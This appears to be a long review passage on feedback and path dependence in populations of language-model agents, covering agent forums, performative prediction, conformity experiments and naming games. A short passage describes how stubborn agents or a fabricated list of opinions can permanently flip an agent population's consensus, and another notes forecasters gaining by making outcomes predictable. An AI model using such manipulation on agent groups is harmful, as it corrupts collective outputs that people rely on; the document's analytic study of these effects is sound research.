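Agents choose what to write and what to vote for, but a small minority does most of the writing. On Moltbook, Dube and colleagues found that 1% of agents produced 76% of all posts and comments. Comments also had a different emphasis from posts. Among those with a substantive topic, governance and moderation accounted for 11% of posts and 15% of comments, while economy and finance accounted for 23% of posts and 20% of comments.

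The ranking algorithm can change a topic's salience even if the agents behave as before. Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, simulated a technology forum whose feed ranked posts by likes plus dislikes, so a post with 20 likes and 20 dislikes would appear above one with 30 likes and no dislikes. Subtracting dislikes from likes would reverse the order, and agents that read from the top of the feed would find different posts and write different replies. Little is known about how strongly ranking steers real agents, and *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* reports no known earlier study of agents as consumers of recommended content.

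Operators write the ranking rule and can also control what reaches the forum from outside. In the simulation, the researchers supplied a fixed catalogue of 1,000 links for agents to share. On Moltbook, the operators' standing instructions reach every agent that fetches them. Operators can therefore influence agents more directly than a newspaper owner can influence readers, because the owner cannot put a sentence into readers' thoughts before they start reading.

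The nearest equivalent of shared meaning is text that many agents load into their context windows, such as popular posts, common instructions and the file of notes in the data centre. Agents also share associations that their models learned in training, before the agents interacted. An operator can delete the text quickly, but removing a learned association usually requires changing the model.

### Where the comparison breaks down

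People can compare the news with their own lives. A voter who reads that crime is falling may still have been burgled. An agent on a closed forum has no such check unless someone gives it tools that reach the outside world. Tomašević and colleagues conclude that language-model agents cannot reinterpret norms independently and can only mirror realities that people have already established. If so, agents would take part in social construction only by passing on human conventions. But this is a premise of their simulation, not a result. Their agents had no internal memory and pursued no goals of their own, so the study was unlikely to show them inventing much.

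*Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues, 2026) leaves more room for invention. It agrees that agents start with extensive social knowledge from training, but argues that interaction can produce new norms that nobody programmed. The data-centre example is compatible with this view, because the agents know from training what a rule is, but the rule about amber reports came from one agent's experience on a busy night.

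Shared training is a more serious problem for the comparison with agenda-setting. McCombs and Shaw could dismiss a common cause for the agreement between voters and journalists because voters had few other sources of information. Agents built on the same model have an obvious common cause. If a thousand of them write about memory after reading posts about memory, the posts may have influenced them, or they may all have been inclined to write about memory anyway. A study of Moltbook modeled on the Chapel Hill study could therefore find a near-perfect correlation between what agents read and what they write about without any transfer of salience.

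Common training also reduces how much we can learn from a large population of agents. If the outputs of each pair of agents have a correlation of 0.1, the average over 1,000 agents is as variable as the average over about ten independent ones. Adding more agents will not cancel out even a small bias in the shared model.

Differences in memory weaken the comparison with Berger and Luckmann in particular. People who have internalised a convention keep it when they leave the room. Because most Moltbook agents forget what they read when a session ends, the platform has externalisation and objectivation, but only a brief form of internalisation. If the data-centre operators deleted the notes and the log, a human night shift would still remember the rule about amber labels, but the next agents would have only their training to rely on.

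Memory may also affect who talks to whom. Tomašević and colleagues modelled their simulation on Voat, a real forum, but their agents had fewer repeated interactions than Voat's users. The researchers link this to the agents' lack of memory. The fifty agents described earlier, on three simulated platforms, could write to their own memories and formed lasting pairs. The two studies differ in many other ways, so the contrast is only suggestive.

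### Whether the comparison predicts anything new

A sceptic can say that the social theories only rename the parts of a feedback loop, because the general loop of Darbari and colleagues, s_{t+1} = F(s_t, a_t), can already describe any behaviour that agenda-setting describes. With a suitable rule F, it can describe a fading news story, a sudden jump or a rule about amber reports.

The sceptic can add that the theories were built for people. In *The Death of Policy Process Theories?*, Lemor (2026) argues that the main theories of policymaking, including punctuated equilibrium, assume that people produce political information, that identifiable gatekeepers filter it, that it reflects authentic public opinion, that it can be distinguished from noise, and that it is grounded in verifiable events. Lemor thinks machine-written text undermines all five assumptions in human politics. Most look even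 weaker on a forum without people. The exception is the assumption about gatekeepers, because a ranking rule and its owner are easier to identify than a newsroom's habits.

But the general loop predicts nothing until someone specifies F, which social theory can help with. Agenda-setting suggests that a push will move topics more than opinions. Punctuated equilibrium suggests that changes in topic will be heavy-tailed, at least where many issues compete for limited shared attention, as on a trending list. Berger and Luckmann's account suggests that a convention will outlast the agents who started it for as long as the record survives. Each of these predictions could be false for agents. Lemor's objection does not settle the matter either, because heavy-tailed changes can occur without opinions, as they do when sand slides down a sandpile. If scarce attention and accumulation are enough to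 cause jumps, agents may show them too.

Recent work has mostly extended the concepts and has not yet tested such predictions. Camaj et al. propose a model of agenda-setting in which AI agents are actors, platforms are structural gatekeepers, and influence can run in several directions. In reviewing social media research, they found much about users but comparatively little about platform design. Elishar and Ariel add algorithmic curation and networked intermediaries in *Revisiting Agenda-Setting Theory in Hybrid Media Ecosystems*, but their account concerns liberal democracies with human audiences. poltextLAB's *Agenda-setting studies in public policy in the age of AI* (2026) announces a review of fifty years of research in which AI appears chiefly as a tool for classifying texts.

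Agent forums would allow a much sharper test than any of this. A researcher could save the complete state of a forum, start hundreds of copies from it, and insert one, two, four or eight posts on a new topic. In a linear feedback model, doubling the number of inserted posts would, on average, double the response, whatever else the forum was discussing. If agendas are punctuated, the topic would soon disappear from most copies but spread widely in a few, and its chance of spreading would depend on what was already prominent. The researcher could also measure the agents' stated opinions before and after, to see whether they moved less than the topics did. Researchers can't restart an electorate this way. King and colleagues spent nearly five years coordinating with news outlets, and their 35 trials produced 70 weeks to compare.

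## The view that the data settle when feedback is weak enough

Inserting posts into copies of a forum would show how strongly agents react to new material. An older body of theory, which began with economic forecasts, gives a limit on how strong such reactions can be before the data stop settling. Under its assumptions, feedback below a certain strength always dies away and leaves the population in a single stable state.

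### Forecasts that stay correct when the public reacts

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could reliably forecast the economy in public, because people would act on the forecast and so change the outcome. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election forecasts, replied that a forecast can influence an outcome and still be correct.

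Suppose some voters like to support an underdog. A candidate would get 60% of the vote if a poll forecast 0%, and each point in the forecast lowers the candidate's share by 0.2 points. If p is the published forecast, the result is R(p) = 0.6 − 0.2p. A forecast of 60% would lead to a result of 48%, but a forecast of 50% would lead to a result of exactly 50%.

At least one correct forecast exists whenever R is continuous and the outcome is bounded. A vote share, for example, lies between 0 and 1, so R(p) − p is at least zero when the forecast p is 0 and at most zero when p is 1. Because R is continuous, the difference must equal zero for some forecast in that range. That forecast is correct, and is a fixed point of R. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same conclusion for forecasts of several quantities at once.

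If the reaction jumps, there may be no such point. Suppose that all the agents on a network use a certain server when the published forecast of its load is 50% or less, and none of them use it when the forecast is higher. Every forecast is then wrong. A forecaster can still be nearly right on average by randomising. If it tosses a coin each day to choose between publishing 50% and 51%, the average forecast is 50.5% and the average load is 50%. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster can efficiently learn randomised rules of this kind from data, even if the outcome jumps with the forecast, as long as outcomes are bounded. The guarantee applies only to a chosen collection of tests. The coin-toss forecasts would fail a test restricted to days with a 50% forecast, because the load on those days is 100%.

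Economists have also questioned how much the 1954 result covers. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses a very narrow class of data. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that to publish the correct value, a forecaster must know R, including how far the public will believe the forecast. If voters react only half as strongly as the pollster assumes, the result is 0.6 − 0.1p, so a forecast of 50% produces a result of 55%.

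A forecaster who doesn't know R can use trial and error, publishing each result as the next forecast. In the original poll, a first forecast of 60% leads to results of 48%, then 50.4%, then 49.92%. This is the simplest case of retraining on data that the previous model influenced.

### When repeated retraining converges

In 2020 Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt turned this procedure into a general theory called performative prediction. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) surveys the work that followed. The theory replaces the fixed data distribution of ordinary machine learning with a distribution map D. For each model with parameters w, D(w) is the distribution of the data that arises after the model is deployed and the world reacts to it. The loss ℓ(w; z) measures how badly the model does on a data point z.

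A model w* is performatively stable if no other model does better on the data that w* brings about:

w* minimises E_{z∼D(w*)} ℓ(w; z) over all w.

A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each candidate is scored on the data that it would itself bring about:

w° minimises E_{z∼D(w)} ℓ(w; z) over all w.

Developers can check whether a deployed model is stable by fitting the best model to the data collected after deployment and seeing whether it does better on those data. They can't check for optimality this way, because the data don't show what another model would have produced if deployed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, since the data at a stable point give no reason to change the model.

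Repeated risk minimisation is an idealised form of retraining in which each new model has the lowest possible loss on the data from the previous one. Whether it converges depends on three quantities:

- ε is the sensitivity of the data. If two models are a distance d apart, the distributions they bring about are at most εd apart in Wasserstein-1 distance.
- γ is the strong convexity of the loss. The loss curves upward in w at least as steeply as the parabola γw²/2, so it has only one minimum, and its slope grows by at least γ for each unit of distance from there.
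- β is the joint smoothness of the loss. If the model or a data point moves by a distance d, the slope changes by at most βd.

Under the central theorem of the 2020 paper, retraining converges to a unique stable point if ε < γ/β. Each round multiplies the distance from that point by at most εβ/γ.

This follows from comparing two developers whose models start a distance d apart. Their data differ by at most εd, so at any given w the slopes of their expected losses differ by at most βεd. Each developer then retrains to the point where the slope on their own data is zero. On the other developer's data, the slope at that point is at most βεd. Since slopes grow by at least γ per unit of distance from a minimum, the two new models are at most βεd/γ apart. If εβ/γ is below 1, every round brings the models closer. A model that starts at the stable point stays there, so the other model must approach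 that point.

For the poll, we can use half the squared error as the loss, which makes γ and β equal to 1. The sensitivity ε is 0.2, and the error does fall to a fifth of its size each round, from 10 points to 2, then 0.4, then 0.08.

If any of the three conditions fails, retraining may not converge. Convexity without a minimum amount of curvature is not enough. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), another survey, adds that exact convergence takes infinitely many rounds, so developers stop when the updates become small. When feedback is strong, however, updates can be small even far from the stable point. If each round removes only 1% of the remaining distance, a developer who stops at an update of 0.01 is still about 1 unit away.

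### Many learners and the spectral radius

With many learners, a disturbance can pass from one to another and come back. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, track these paths with a matrix. Each agent i deploys a model w_i, and the data distribution D(w) depends on the whole list w = (w₁, …, w_k). The agent's expected loss from choosing u when the deployed models are w is F_i(u; w), and its best response B_i(w) is the u that minimises this loss. If every agent's model is its best response to w, then w is a performatively stable point.

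The constant μ_i is the strong convexity of agent i's expected loss in its own choice of model. The constant a_ij measures how much agent j can disturb agent i. If agent j's model changes by an amount of size d, the slope of agent i's expected loss changes by at most a_ij·d.

Mahrous and Di Pietro use these constants to limit how far agent i will move when the deployed models change from w to w′:

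1. Let u be the agent's best response to w, and u′ its best response to w′. The slope of F_i(·; w) is zero at u, and the slope of F_i(·; w′) is zero at u′.
2. By strong convexity, the slope of F_i(·; w) at u′ has a size of at least μ_i‖u − u′‖.
3. Since the slope of F_i(·; w′) at u′ is zero, the slope in step 2 is entirely due to the change of deployed models. Its size is therefore at most Σ_j a_ij‖w_j − w′_j‖.
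4. Combining the two bounds and dividing by μ_i gives ‖B_i(w) − B_i(w′)‖ ≤ Σ_j (a_ij/μ_i)‖w_j − w′_j‖.

The numbers a_ij/μ_i form a matrix Γ, which Mahrous and Di Pietro call the reflexivity matrix. If d_t lists the distance between two histories of the population in round t for each agent, then each entry of d_{t+1} is at most the matching entry of Γd_t. In the long run, repeated multiplication by Γ scales a disturbance each round by the spectral radius ρ(Γ), the largest absolute eigenvalue of Γ. If ρ(Γ) is below 1, the population has exactly one performatively stable point, and repeated retraining converges to it from any start. With a single agent, this condition reduces to the one in the 2020 theory.

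For the two forecasters, each of whom observes 1 plus c times the other's last forecast, μ₁ = μ₂ = 1 and the matrix is

Γ = [0 c; c 0],

with a spectral radius of c for positive c. At c = 0.8 the spectral radius is 0.8, so the forecasts must converge. Starting from 0, they go to 1, 1.8 and 2.44 on their way to 5. An older test, from work by Narang and colleagues in 2023, combines the agents' sensitivities into a single number, which must be below 1. For this pair it gives √(0.8² + 0.8²) ≈ 1.13 and so cannot certify that the forecasts settle, though they do.

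The difference between the tests grows with the population. If 100 forecasters form a ring and each follows only one neighbour, c must be below 0.1 to pass the older test but only below 1 to pass the spectral test. But many weak links can add up to strong feedback. If each of 100 forecasters responds to all 99 others with a strength of 0.02, each link is one-fortieth as strong as in the pair, yet the spectral radius is 99 × 0.02 = 1.98. A forum where everyone reads the same trending page is probably more like this second arrangement than the ring.

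A spectral radius only slightly below 1 gives a weak guarantee in practice. If each round of retraining multiplies a disturbance by 0.5, reducing it a thousandfold takes about 10 rounds. At 0.8 it takes 31, and at 0.99 it takes almost 690, or about 57 years for developers who retrain monthly. Errors in retraining also accumulate. Mahrous and Di Pietro show that if each round multiplies the existing disturbance by α and adds an error of at most η, the population ends up within η/(1 − α) of the stable point. An error of 0.1 per round leaves it within 0.5 when α is 0.8, but only within 10 when α is 0.99.

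Disturbances can also grow before they shrink. Suppose agent A keeps half of its own deviation each round and adds ten times B's, while B keeps half of its own. The spectral radius is 0.5, yet if B deviates by 1, A deviates by 10 in each of the next two rounds, then by 7.5 and 5. Someone who watched only the first few rounds could conclude that the population was unstable.

### What happens above the threshold

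Mahrous and Di Pietro describe a phase transition at a spectral radius of 1, but their result for systems above 1 is much narrower than their result for systems below it. It covers one family of systems that they construct, with a spectral radius of 1 + δ. Each system contains a hidden effect of size Δ, and the agents can learn whether it is positive or negative only from noisy observations. The equilibrium is at either Δ/δ or −Δ/δ, depending on the effect's sign.

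The noise has a variance of 8Δ²/δ, which is large enough that no learner can reliably infer the sign within 1/(2δ) rounds. A population on the wrong side of zero loses at least Δ²/2 per round compared with the equilibrium. The expected total loss therefore grows in proportion to time for up to 1/(2δ) rounds, whatever learning rule the agents use and even if they share all their observations.

This horizon shrinks as feedback strengthens, from 50 rounds at a spectral radius of 1.01 to 5 rounds at 1.1. Above 1.5 it is less than one round, so the bound gives no information. The proof still shows that no general guarantee of good learning can extend past a spectral radius of 1, because such a guarantee would have to cover the constructed family too.

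Other systems above the threshold may still be learnable. With c = 1.1, the two forecasters move away from their stationary state under repeated retraining. But if they worked out the rule that produces their data, they could both switch to forecasting −10 and be right in every later round.

Retraining itself can also converge above the threshold, because Γ contains only the sizes of the influences, not their signs. Suppose A's next deviation is 0.6 times its current deviation plus 0.6 times B's, and B's next deviation is 0.6 times its current deviation minus 0.6 times A's. The spectral radius of Γ is 1.2, but the influences partly cancel, so the overall deviation shrinks by about 15% a round. Mahrous and Di Pietro therefore warn that a value above 1 does not establish instability.

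### How faster learning leads to chaos

Many learners take small steps towards a better model instead of retraining completely, and the size of these steps can decide whether they converge. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) studies agents that all predict the same outcome, such as hedge funds that forecast a price. Agent i has influence λ_i on the outcome (for a fund, this might be its capital), and L is the sum of these influences. The outcome moves against the predictions. In this setting, the performatively stable point is also optimal.

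In their simulated example, each model puts a weight p on one feature and 1 − p on another. When all agents start with the same model and use the same learning rate η, their common weight follows

p_{t+1} = p_t / [p_t + (1 − p_t)·exp(α(p_t − 0.7))], where α = 20η(1 + L).

The stable point is 0.7. The next value of p is lower when p is above this point and higher when p is below it. α determines how strongly the agents correct, and it rises with both their learning rate and their total influence. Piliouras and Yu report chaos at L = 14 and η = 0.05. The other rows of the table use lower learning rates in the same formula.

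| Learning rate η (L = 14) | Weight p, starting from 0.2 | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.20, 0.53, 0.65, 0.68, 0.69 | approaches 0.7 |
| 0.04 | 0.20, 0.99, 0.76, 0.61, 0.82 | ends up alternating between about 0.94 and 0.46 |
| 0.05 | 0.20, 1.00, 0.84, 0.39, 0.98 | irregular |

The agents see the same kind of data in every row and have the same stable point available, but at the higher rates they overshoot it. In the simulations, their behaviour was still irregular when they estimated their gradients from small samples, and the size of their prediction errors became irregular too.

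Piliouras and Yu prove two general results about such systems. For a given set of influences, the agents converge if their learning rates are low enough and not too unequal, apart from some exceptional cases. For a given learning rate, however low, the system becomes chaotic once the total influence passes some limit. The proof of chaos covers models with two features and agents that share one learning rate. It establishes Li-Yorke chaos, which means that there are uncountably many starting points such that any two of the resulting histories repeatedly come arbitrarily close and separate again. Such starting points can be so sparse that a random start would almost never hit one, so the simulations are useful additional evidence.

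The second result is worrying for a growing population only if newcomers add to the total influence. A new hedge fund that brings new capital adds to it. A new agent on a forum may only take attention from the others, in which case L stays about the same however many agents join.

Chaos does not rule out a stationary distribution either, since agents that all start at exactly 0.7 stay there at any learning rate.

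The top row of the table also shows that slow learners can settle when feedback is far above the threshold for complete retraining. With L = 14, agents that retrained completely in every round would respond to a small common shift in their weights with a shift 14 times as large in the opposite direction. Slow learners avoid this overshoot by taking small steps. For example, the two forecasters with c = −1 alternate between 0 and 1 for ever, but if each moved only halfway towards its latest outcome, both would go from 0 to 0.5 and stay there.

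When agents reinforce each other, caution slows the growth of a deviation but does not stop it. With c = 1.1, moving halfway reduces the growth from 10% to 5% a round. Palacio-Vera similarly distinguishes "hermits" from "trackers". Hermits do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a traffic jam. Trackers do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. In that model, a group with a significant share of hermits has a stable equilibrium, while in a group of trackers expectations are self-fulfilling. Agents that upvote whatever is already popular behave like trackers, so lower learning rates alone may not settle them.

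### Whether the conditions hold for language-model agents

Language models don't meet the theorem's condition that the loss be strongly convex. A strongly convex loss has a single minimum. Swapping two internal units of a neural network, along with all their connections, gives a different list of weights but leaves the network's function unchanged. If one of these lists minimises the loss, so does the other, and the loss therefore cannot be strongly convex in the weights.

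The convergence proof therefore does not apply to them, but they might still converge for other reasons. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023), prove that repeated retraining can converge with a non-convex loss under a somewhat different assumption about how the data respond to the model. Farina and Perdomo, in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), make no regularity assumptions about the distribution map, but their guarantee covers a mixture of the models deployed over time, and the latest model need not settle. Both results weaken the objection about convexity. Only measurement can show whether a forum of agents satisfies Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel's assumption about the data.

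A second difficulty is that the theory describes retraining, while agents on a forum such as Moltbook mostly change their output without being retrained. An agent writing a reply is not choosing weights to minimise a loss. The argument about shrinking disturbances can still apply, because it depends only on the final inequality in the derivation, which limits how far one agent's output moves when another's does. A researcher could estimate those limits by changing one agent's message and rerunning the others. But this requires a measure of distance between texts, and small changes in wording can have large effects. Adding "not" to "approve the payment" changes few characters but may reverse what the next agent does. The limits could then be too large to guarantee that disturbances shrink.

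Mahrous and Di Pietro's theorem assumes a fixed matrix, but the network between agents also changes. Suppose that on odd days A reacts to B with a strength of 2 while B reacts to nobody, and on even days they swap roles. Each day's matrix has a spectral radius of 0, so a disturbance would die out within two days if either arrangement were permanent. But when the arrangements alternate, a deviation in B on the first morning doubles as it passes to A and doubles again as it returns to B, so it quadruples every two days. Checking a forum's feedback one day at a time could therefore miss an instability caused by changes in the network.

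None of these papers measures the constants for deployed agents. Mahrous and Di Pietro use only synthetic simulations and leave testing whether estimates of ρ(Γ) predict instability in real systems to future work. They explain that each a_ij is counterfactual, since it describes how one agent would respond if another had deployed something different. Ordinary records can give wrong estimates of a_ij when agents share a language model, because an update to the model changes all the agents at once. Experiments can separate this effect from influence between agents, but they cover only the situations researchers try, whereas the theorem requires a limit that holds for every possible list of deployed models. Measurements near the current state can support the more modest claim that the population would return there after a small disturbance.

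The basic framework also treats the deployment of a model as the only reason the data shift, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note. On a live forum, owners rewrite instructions and new models arrive, which can move the stable point. If it moves steadily by 0.1 per round and the population removes 20% of its remaining distance in each round, the population will trail about 0.5 behind while the movement continues. The data will then keep drifting, even though the agents' feedback is weak enough for the data to settle if the stable point were fixed.

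### Why a stable point can be a bad one

Even when retraining converges, the result may be worse than what came before. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can be performatively stable and match the observed frequencies perfectly, yet have the highest possible loss and explain none of the variation in outcomes.

Even when feedback is weak enough for repeated retraining to converge, the result can be less accurate than another forecast. Suppose a forecaster publishes the probability p that a post will reach a forum's front page, and agents upvote posts with high forecasts, so that the true probability becomes 0.05 + 0.9p. The feedback strength is 0.9, which is below 1, so retraining converges to the only stable point, p = 0.5. Half the posts then reach the front page, and the average squared error is 0.25. A forecaster who always published 1 would be right about 95% of posts and have an average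 squared error of 0.05.

Retraining makes the forecasts worse. A forecaster who starts at p = 0.9 has an error of about 0.12. In the data, only 86% of posts reached the front page, so the next forecast is 0.86, and the error rises to about 0.15. Each further round brings the forecast closer to the observed frequency but makes the outcome harder to predict, until the error reaches 0.25, the worst possible for any constant forecast.

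With weaker feedback, the same stable point can be the best one. If the true probability is 0.5 + c(p − 0.5), the average squared error is 0.25 + (1 − 2c)(p − 0.5)². The stable forecast of 0.5 is the best constant forecast when c is below 0.5, and the worst when c is between 0.5 and 1. Retraining converges in both cases, so a developer can't tell from convergence which one applies.

Choosing the model with the lowest loss after deployment creates a different problem, because it also rewards making outcomes more predictable. A comment on the Alignment Forum post *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* explains that a forecaster rewarded for accuracy can gain in this way as well as by being more accurate. In the front-page example, such a forecaster would publish either 1 for every post, although the true probability would then be 0.95, or 0 for every post, although it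 would then be 0.05. Both choices have the same low error, but nearly every post reaches the front page under the first and almost none do under the second.

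## The view that history selects among several stable states

A population whose feedback is too strong to guarantee a unique stable point may still settle. It may have several stable states, with early events determining which one it reaches, a property called path dependence. A researcher could then know every agent's decision rule exactly and still be unable to say which state the population is in.

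### One equation with two outcomes

Suppose each agent in a very large population holds opinion A or opinion B. The balance m is the share holding A minus the share holding B, so it lies between −1 and 1. In each round, every agent sees the balance and chooses A with probability ½[1 + tanh(βm + h)]. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1 and has a slope of 1 at zero. The constant β is the strength of conformity, and h is the agents' own bias towards A. The next balance is then tanh(βm + h), and the population is at rest when

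m = tanh(βm + h).

Physicists use this equation to describe magnets. They call it a mean-field equation because each member responds to the average of the others. Without bias (h = 0), it gives the following results.

| Conformity β | Balance in successive rounds | Stable states |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10, 0.05, 0.02, 0.01 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.32, 0.44, 0.58 | about +0.86 and −0.86 |

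With β = 1.5, a start at −0.10 gives the same numbers with minus signs. Two populations of identical agents can therefore end up with 93% holding A in one and 93% holding B in the other. An even split is also a solution, but it is unstable because a small lead grows by about half each round. Near either stable state, each round multiplies a disturbance by β(1 − m²), or about 0.39, so the disturbance shrinks. Feedback can be too strong for a guarantee that covers every starting point and still be weak enough near each stable state to keep the population there.

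A bias towards A shrinks the range of starting points that lead to the B state. With β = 1.5 and h = 0.1, the stable states are +0.89 and −0.80, and the boundary between them is at −0.21. If more than about 60% of the agents start with B, the population ends with 90% on B, even though each agent is biased towards A. The B state disappears once h exceeds about 0.21.

In a finite population the agents' choices are partly random, so a run will eventually cross from one state to the other. By the theory of finite Markov chains, the population therefore has a single stationary distribution, which under this rule has two peaks. But with β = 1.5 and no bias, 50 agents who update one at a time stay near one peak for an average of several thousand rounds, and 500 agents for an average of more than 10²⁵. Physicists call such long-lived states metastable. History matters for as long as anyone is likely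 to observe the larger population, though not in the infinite long run.

### Conformity in nine language models

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested whether language-model agents follow this equation. They used nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions, most of them political and a few on topics such as pizza versus pasta. In each simulation, 50 copies of one model each held one of the two opinions. At every step the researchers picked one agent at random, showed it a shuffled list of the other agents' opinions under random names, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agents had no memory and did not see their own previous opinion.

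To measure conformity and bias, the researchers recorded how often an agent chose the first opinion at different balances and fitted the tanh curve to the results. The curve fitted almost all models and pairs well. (They write the argument as β(m + h), so their h is the one used here divided by β.) Each combination of a model and an opinion pair then becomes a point on a phase diagram, a map with conformity on one axis and bias on the other. A boundary separates the region with two stable states from the region with one. In the notation used here, two states exist if β is above 1 and

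|h| < βm_c − artanh(m_c), where m_c = √(1 − 1/β)

and artanh is the inverse of tanh.

For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the pairs had two stable states. The share was about 60% for a small version of Google's Gemini and 30% for a small version of OpenAI's ChatGPT. In one of Gemma's pairs, "gender self-identification" against "biological sex classification", populations that started evenly split always moved to the first opinion. When 70% started with the second, some runs ended with each opinion, and when 90% did, nearly all runs stayed with the second. With "renewable energy" against "fossil fuels", Gemma populations chose renewable energy from every starting split.

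The researchers also started simulations with 95% of agents on the disfavoured side, using 20 random pairs for each model. The boundary correctly separated the pairs that stayed there from those that returned. This agreement is not very surprising, because the mean-field equation should describe a large population well if every agent sees every opinion and responds only to the balance. The measured conformity is more informative. It is often strong enough to hold a majority in place against the model's own bias.

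De Marzo and colleagues call a group's state misaligned if it is contrary to the group's own leaning. A Gemma population that leans towards pizza but settles on pasta is misaligned in this sense, but it has done nothing harmful. They conclude that tests of individual agents do not guarantee the behaviour of a group. This is right for tests in which an agent sees no other opinions, but the researchers obtained β and h by showing single agents lists of opinions. Individual tests can therefore be used to predict which stable states a group has, if they cover the social situations that the agent will meet. They can't be used to determine which of those states a particular group has reached, because that depends on the group's past.

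### How a temporary minority causes a lasting shift

If a population has two stable states, outsiders can move it from one to the other and then leave. For example, 50 ordinary agents with β = 1.5 and no bias have settled on B at a balance of −0.86. Some stubborn agents who always support A then join, and the ordinary agents respond to the combined balance. The mean-field equation gives the following results for the ordinary agents.

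| Stubborn agents added | Balance while they are present | Balance after they leave |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.69 | −0.86 |
| 5 | +0.87 | +0.86 |

The fifth stubborn agent makes the B state disappear, so the population moves to A. When the stubborn agents leave, the B state exists again, but the population stays in A.

Populations of language models behave similarly. In De Marzo and colleagues' plotted example, 35 stubborn agents permanently shifted the opinions of 50 Gemma agents on gender and sex, while even 225 had no lasting effect on the question of renewable energy. The researchers report that fewer than 10% were enough in some cases, though 35 against 50 is a much larger share. They also raised and lowered the number of stubborn agents gradually. With the same number of stubborn agents, the population held opposite opinions depending on which side had recently been stronger, an effect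 physicists call hysteresis. The agents had no memory, so the past could affect them only through the opinions they currently held.

Agents respond to the majority they see, which may not be the real one. Someone who posts more often, or whom a ranking algorithm favours, can look like a larger group. An attacker doesn't need actual agents, since a made-up list of opinions would have the same effect on any agent that believes it.

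### Conventions among paired agents

Agents can reach a common state without seeing the whole population. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran a naming game with 24 agents. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent could see only its own last five interactions and was not told that it belonged to a group. With three of the four models, the whole population was using a single letter by the fifteenth round. Agents also reached agreement in groups of up to 200 and when choosing from 26 letters.

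Some letters won more often than others, even with models that had shown no preference on their first choice. The researchers traced how this bias arises in Llama 3.1, using only the letters Q and M. Agents without memories chose M 50.8% of the time. After one interaction they were still close to even, because they almost always repeated a success and switched after a failure. After two failures, however, an agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters exchanged, the agent chose Q only 45% of the time. Since mismatches are common at the start, this asymmetry pushes many agents towards M, and their partners then copy them.

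The bias also affected how hard it was to overturn a convention. Some runs included committed agents that always used the other letter. The smallest group of them that could convert everyone ranged from 2% of the population (one agent in 48) to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. In a comparable experiment with people, the threshold was about 25%. Populations of one model abandoned the weaker letter even without committed agents, so consensus on that letter was not a stable state for them.

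Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may be repeating published research about such games. They described the game to 14 models, ten times each, and most identified it as a coordination game and answered that the best move after a success is to repeat it. Flint Ashery and colleagues, in their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), accept that training data may influence outcomes but maintain that interaction can still produce new collective behaviour.

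Recognising the game may explain why agents agree, but it does not explain which letter they agree on, which matters more for path dependence. A preference built into every copy of a model could determine the letter, and early events would then matter very little. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) reports a clear example. In five small models, all of the first 20 interactions were matches, always on the first name in the list. When each agent received the list in its own random order, agreement took longer, but these models still settled on the same name as before. Flint Ashery and colleagues had shuffled their lists from the start, and the winning letter still varied between runs. In their populations, both history and built-in preference seem to affect which letter wins.

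### Why larger groups leave less to chance

The balance between the two changes with the size of the group. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied the naming game with two words, again with a memory of five interactions, so an agent has only 1,365 possible memories. They recorded a model's probability of choosing each word for each memory, then used these probabilities to simulate populations without calling the model again. They could simulate up to a million agents this way, according to Quadir, who described the work for City St George's, University of London.

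Across four models and eleven word pairs, outcomes were more predictable in larger populations. With GPT-4o and the pair "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended on "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and 100% as the population grew. The population size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000. Size could also reverse the outcome. Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

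The mean-field example shows why chance matters less in a large group. With β = 1.5 and h = 0.1, a population ends on B only if fewer than about 40% of its agents start with A. If each agent's first opinion is a coin toss, the share starting with A falls below that threshold in 17% of groups of ten, 1.8% of groups of 100, and less than one in a billion groups of 1,000. But if an outside event starts 70% of the agents on B, a group of 1,000 will end on B even more reliably than a group of ten.

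In large populations, therefore, small accidents among the first few agents no longer matter, but the starting conditions still do if both states are stable. Flint and colleagues found that consensus on the stronger word was stable in most cases, while consensus on the weaker word was stable in only some. For Llama with the words "less" and "more", neither consensus was stable, and large populations remained mixed.

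### Deployment as a push towards a worse state

Trivedi and colleagues apply the idea of several equilibria to whole societies. They argue that introducing a powerful AI system changes what people can do, what they can observe and what is rewarded, and that this can tip a society into a worse equilibrium. The timing and scale of the deployment, and even the design of the system's interface, may determine the outcome. Network effects, infrastructure and habits can then keep the society in the new equilibrium, so that patching the system later does not restore the old one. They define cooperation as the process by which a society selects good equilibria and avoids bad ones.

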